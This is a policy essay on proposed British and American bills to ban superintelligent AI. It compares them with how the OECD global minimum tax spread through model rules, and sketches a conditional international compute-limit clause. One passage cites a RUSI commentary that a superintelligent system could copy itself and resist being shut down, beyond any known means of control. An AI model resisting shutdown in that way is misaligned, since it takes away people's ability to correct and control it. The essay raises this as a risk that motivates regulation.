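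Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills have little chance of passing without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Other bills usually take up the time on Fridays set aside for private members' bills, and a single MP can stop a bill that the House has not debated by calling out an objection.

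The debate apparently did not happen. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, was still announcing a first debate. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, wants limits on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026) in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. A debate of this kind cannot pass a bill. In December 2026 Sobel's bill was therefore still formally before Parliament but not advancing. It will lapse when the parliamentary session ends.

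### Prospects in Congress

Neither house had passed the American bill by December. Like the other AI proposals in Congress, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. President Trump remains the main obstacle after the November elections. His term runs until January 2029, and he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Without his signature, a ban would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress has not yet passed much milder rules, as Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which described the bill as unlikely to pass.

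The sponsors seem to be aiming partly at the 2028 presidential election. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want Democratic candidates to treat the ban as a priority. Some AI company employees have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

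### Whether a ban would hand the lead to others

Opponents in the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, because Chinese developers could continue and, by MIRI's own estimate, would soon catch up. Britain has less to lose from Chinese competition than from researchers moving abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British bill would apply to the company if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, even if the chips were elsewhere, so it could respond by moving its researchers to another country.

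Supporters answer that nobody would benefit from winning this race. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a tool such as a nuclear weapon, could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. It adds that no technical means of controlling such a system is in sight. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's arms treaties with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can agree when the danger is great enough.

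The value of a national ban depends mainly on whether it leads other countries to do the same. If superintelligence can't be controlled, as the supporters believe, a system built abroad would be just as dangerous to Britain, so a national ban offers little protection by itself. If it can be controlled, the ban gives a rival an advantage.

The drafters could have made the strictest rules take effect only once the other leading countries had adopted similar ones. Instead, ControlAI's draft would take effect three months after royal assent regardless of what other countries did, and the American pause would begin at once. Sanders has used other countries' laws as a condition before, in a March 2026 bill that would stop construction of large AI data centres and restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center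 Moratorium Act*. The export restrictions would put pressure on countries that need American chips, but would do less to persuade China.

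## One model law passed country by country

The British and American bills to ban superintelligence differ partly because their drafters had no common text to start from. Governments had one for the minimum tax on large multinational companies. Officials wrote a single set of model rules in 2021, and dozens of countries have since passed them as national law, though no treaty required it.

### The global minimum tax

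In October 2021 more than 135 countries made a political deal through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Companies with annual revenue above €750 million would pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains. The deal was not binding, and even now, according to the OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status*, "there is no requirement for a jurisdiction to introduce such rules".

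A working party of national tax officials drafted the model rules, and the OECD published them that December. A commentary with worked examples followed in March 2022, meant to make tax authorities read the rules the same way. It does not cover every point, as the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2025) acknowledges, so governments keep agreeing on further guidance. The EU adopted a directive based on the rules in late 2022, Britain legislated in 2023, and the first national laws took effect around the start of 2024.

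That was about 27 months after the deal, which is slower than the median treaty in Knowledge Ecology International's sample. But no country had to wait for a minimum number of others to ratify. The other half of the 2021 deal, which would have moved some rights to tax the largest companies to the countries where their customers live, did need a treaty. Officials published a text in 2023 but could not agree to open it for signature. In April 2026 governments were still preparing to resume talks, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026). The need for a treaty may not be the only reason for the delay, because that half would also have moved revenue from some governments to others.

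The OECD (2025) told G20 leaders that more than 65 jurisdictions had passed the minimum tax or taken concrete steps towards it by November 2025. That is nearly half of the 147 members of the group that now manages the rules.

### Why staying out saves a company little

Suppose a company earns €100 million in Country L, which taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and physical assets, the company owes a top-up of 10 per cent, or €10 million. The model rules set the order in which countries may collect it:

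| Which countries have adopted the rules | Who collects the €10 million |
|---|---|
| Country L | Country L |
| The parent company's country, but not L | The parent company's country |
| Neither, but other countries where the company operates | Those countries, in shares based on staff and physical assets |
| None of them | Nobody |

The backstop, which lets other countries collect the top-up, has applied since 2025, according to RegFollower, a tax news service. Each country's share depends half on staff and half on physical assets. If Country B has 60 per cent of the company's staff and 40 per cent of its physical assets, counting only countries that apply the backstop, it collects half the top-up, or €5 million.

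Once enough countries have adopted the rules, the company pays €15 million whatever Country L does. If L stays out, L gives up €10 million to other governments without lowering the company's tax bill. Ireland, long known for its 12.5 per cent corporate tax rate, expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, but wonders whether governments will now compete for companies through tax incentives instead.

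AI has no exact equivalent of this backstop. If one country allows a dangerous training run, no other government can restrict it in that country's place. Others could refuse to buy the finished model or to sell chips to that country, as under the certification proposal. But they would lose trade by doing so, whereas countries that adopt the minimum tax earn money from those that don't.

### Checking whether a law qualifies

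A country's top-up tax has a place in the collection order only if its law "qualifies", meaning it gives results consistent with the model rules. The OECD's *Global minimum tax* (2025) describes a fast-track check that governments agreed on in 2024. A government certifies its own law, and the OECD adds the law to a public list once the process is complete. The Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman joined the list in May 2026, according to EY (2026). Full reviews, in which other governments examine the legislation, were due to begin in the second half of 2026, more than two years after the first laws took effect.

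The delay is tolerable for a tax, where an error costs some governments money, but it would be much more serious for a limit on training. If a government wrongly certified its own AI law, its companies could finish several large training runs before anyone reviewed the law.

### The exemption for American companies

The backstop also allowed other countries to tax an American company's profits in the United States if American tax on them was below 15 per cent. President Trump withdrew from the deal in January 2025, complaining of "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income", and threatened to retaliate. Congress considered a new tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop, but dropped it after the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exempt companies with American parents.

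All 147 members approved the exemption in January 2026. American groups no longer face the parent-country rule or the backstop, on the grounds that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits adequately (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). They still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its borders (Weil, *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*). In principle other countries can apply for the same treatment, but in January only the United States met the criteria (RSM, 2026).

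If the company in the example were American, Country L could still collect the €10 million. But if L did not, no other country could collect it under the model rules, and only American tax law would prevent a low rate. L would therefore have more reason to stay out and attract American companies.

RegFollower (2026) reports that critics call the exemption a carve-out for powerful multinationals and expect it to shift tax reform towards the United Nations. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency quoted by the International Bar Association, says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. That seems fair, since the other governments kept most of the system and avoided American retaliation. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) promises a later review of whether competition remains fair.

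A large state that refused the common rules thus got the others to accept its own law as good enough. The tax could still work because a German company's payments are worth having even if an American competitor pays less. A compute limit that exempted American developers would not cover many of the most capable models, and China would have little reason to follow it.

### What parliaments have done together on AI

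The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) has 183 national parliaments as members. In October 2024, its assembly unanimously adopted a resolution, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy*. The resolution urges parliaments to develop "robust legal frameworks" for AI quickly, according to the union's British group, BGIPU, but leaves them to write their own.

In November 2025 more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia and issued the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). They called for rapid agreement on red lines for AI but did not propose any. Most of the 13 recommendations concern how parliaments work, such as training members, holding inquiries and reviewing existing laws. One recommends a shared online platform to help with tasks including legislative drafting. Its common core, which countries could adapt, would be a set of tools for parliamentary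 staff, and each parliament could use them to draft a different law.

The IPU also runs a tracker, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). It covered 37 countries in June 2025 and 68 by May 2026, although some of the increase may come from better records. The entries vary widely. Brazil's congress has more than 40 AI bills before it, Cyprus has passed a law on deepfakes, and China relies on interim rules issued by government agencies.

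In July 2026 the IPU and its partners held sessions at three international meetings in Geneva on AI and digital policy. Members of parliament compared their countries' laws and asked for more technical help, according to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026).

None of this work has produced a common legal text, but two regional assemblies have shown that legislators can write one. The assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, adopted a model law on AI in April 2025 and sent it to its members' parliaments, according to IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* (2025). A committee had approved the draft six weeks earlier. The model law aims to set common terms and principles, and provides for state support to spread the use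 of AI (IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025)).

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) offers countries basic material for writing their own laws in its *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* (2024). The model law consists mostly of principles and rights, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision, and deliberately leaves wide room for technical change. Legislators can cite such a text without agreeing on any particular rule. A model law to limit AI training would need much more exact wording.

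### What a common AI law would contain

Every country would first have to adopt the same wording to define a training run, a developer and the method of counting compute. Otherwise, national laws could differ on details such as the treatment of synthetic training data, as those of the EU and California may already do.

The model law would require developers to declare training runs above one threshold and prohibit runs above a higher one. It would allow inspectors to enter data centres and examine records. Each country would choose its own regulator and court procedure, and could set fines above an agreed minimum. The model law would need to mark which clauses legislators could change, because even a small exemption for government projects could make the limit useless.

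Developers could report on a common form, listing the chips used, their location, the dates of the run, the total compute and the results of safety tests. The minimum tax has a form like this, which a company can file in one country and tax authorities then pass to the others. The first exchanges are due in December 2026. They require an agreement between the authorities, so even this method needs some international agreement. An AI version would need stricter secrecy rules, because a rival government could learn a lot from a list of a company's chips and test results.

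Regulators could also accept one another's audits. A British regulator might rely on an American auditor's report if both countries accredited auditors by the same standard and the auditor had full access to the model. The British regulator should keep the right to demand a second test. Otherwise a government could accredit a lenient auditor for its leading company, and every other country would have to accept the result.

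To keep the laws alike as technology changes, each could use dynamic reference to a common annex. The Isle of Man has done something similar for the minimum tax. According to the specialist site OECD Pillars, the island's Treasury made an order in June 2026 that treats the OECD's list of qualifying laws as guidance that updates over time and adds the January package to the rules for interpreting the tax. The order still needed parliament's approval, more than five months after the OECD announced the package.

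Without a treaty, countries would also have to give somebody authority over the AI annex. The participating regulators could form a committee that adopted lower limits by a two-thirds vote, and each legislature could have 60 days to reject a change for its own country. A country that rejected a change would no longer have an equivalent law, which matters if other countries' limits depend on its having one.

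### A conditional clause for a compute limit

A conditional clause brings a national rule into force, or suspends it, depending on what other countries do. Suppose Britain, the United States and China each considered a law naming the other two. In outline, it might provide that:

1. After the start date, nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above any lower limit in the common annex.
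2. The start date is 90 days after a certifier finds that all three countries have enacted equivalent limits.
3. An equivalent limit is no higher, counts compute in the same way, covers military projects, and has penalties and working inspectors.
4. A law counts as enacted even if it is waiting only for the other two.
5. If a named country repeals its limit or stops enforcing it, the limit here lapses after six months unless the legislature extends it.
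6. Duties to report training runs and register chips begin at once.

Without the fourth provision, the British limit could not take effect until the American and Chinese limits did, and neither of those could take effect until the British one did. All three legislatures could then pass the law without any limit ever taking effect.

Some American states have used a similar clause. Since 2007 they have enacted an agreement to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, which takes effect once the member states together hold a majority of electors. It had not taken effect by the 2024 election. No single state can veto the agreement, because any combination of states with enough electors can bring it into force. An AI clause could hardly work that way, since a limit that did not cover the United States or China would achieve little.

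### Who would certify the other countries' laws

Letting each country certify itself, as for the minimum tax, would be quick but too easy to abuse. If each country's minister judged the other countries instead, a minister under pressure from AI companies could always find some defect in foreign inspections. A joint panel of experts from the three countries would be more credible and could set a single start date, but it might deadlock if its members followed instructions from their governments.

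In the United States, the president would probably have to make the final finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, which required the president to suspend duty-free imports from countries whose own tariffs he found unreasonable. A clause that let a foreign panel bring an American criminal law into force would be more vulnerable to a court challenge, for the reasons the D.C. Circuit gave in the methyl bromide case. Congress could have the panel publish its evidence and require the president to accept or reject it within 30 days.

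The certifier would have to look at enforcement as well as the text of each law, and allow for delays like those in applying the new chemical weapons schedules. If equivalence ended whenever one country was a few weeks late in adopting a lower limit, the arrangement could collapse by accident. A grace period of perhaps 90 days, during which the old limit would still apply in the late country, would avoid this.

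### If one country repeals its limit

If China repealed its law, the outline would keep British and American companies bound for another six months, long enough for a Chinese company to complete several much larger training runs. A shorter period would reduce that advantage, but also leave less time for diplomacy and make each country more likely to abandon the limit because of a rumour.

The model law could require six months' notice before any repeal took effect, but a legislature can normally repeal the notice rule too. A treaty is better here because leaving without the required notice would breach it.

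### Whether everyone would wait

The clause reduces the disadvantage of acting first, because a country's developers remain free to train models until their main rivals are bound. But it does not reward acting first, whereas early adopters of the minimum tax collect revenue. A government could also pass the law to look responsible, confident that another country would never meet the condition.

This is why the reporting duties should start immediately. They would burden developers little compared with a limit, and would give each country inspectors and records before the limit took effect. Legislators could also set a two-year deadline. If the condition were still unmet by then, they would have to vote on whether to impose the limit alone, drop it or change the list of named countries.

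### Whether early laws harden differences

Once a law is in force, companies build their records around its definitions, courts interpret them, and officials become reluctant to start again. The global minimum tax illustrates this risk. Congress created an American minimum tax on foreign profits in 2017, four years before the international deal. That tax lets companies average their profits across countries, whereas the model rules test each country separately. Congress never rewrote it to match, and other governments eventually accepted the American system alongside their own. National bans on CFC spray cans may have similarly delayed the ozone talks.

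Early laws can also spread. According to the IPU, the EU's AI Act has influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. The IPU's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future* also describes Brazil's main AI bill as aligned with the Act. But these countries have mostly borrowed the EU's method of sorting uses of AI by risk, which would not limit the training of AI models. They would also have had no finished law to copy if the EU had waited for a worldwide text.

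The objection therefore applies less to a regulator, inspection powers and chip records. These would be useful under almost any later agreement, so legislators have little reason to delay them. Definitions and thresholds are riskier, and a law could put them in regulations that expire after a few years or that a minister must replace once a common text exists. In May 2026 the IPU still listed Brazil's main bill as before the Chamber of Deputies and Chile's as before the Senate. If the bills have not yet passed, legislators in both countries could add such a clause by amendment.
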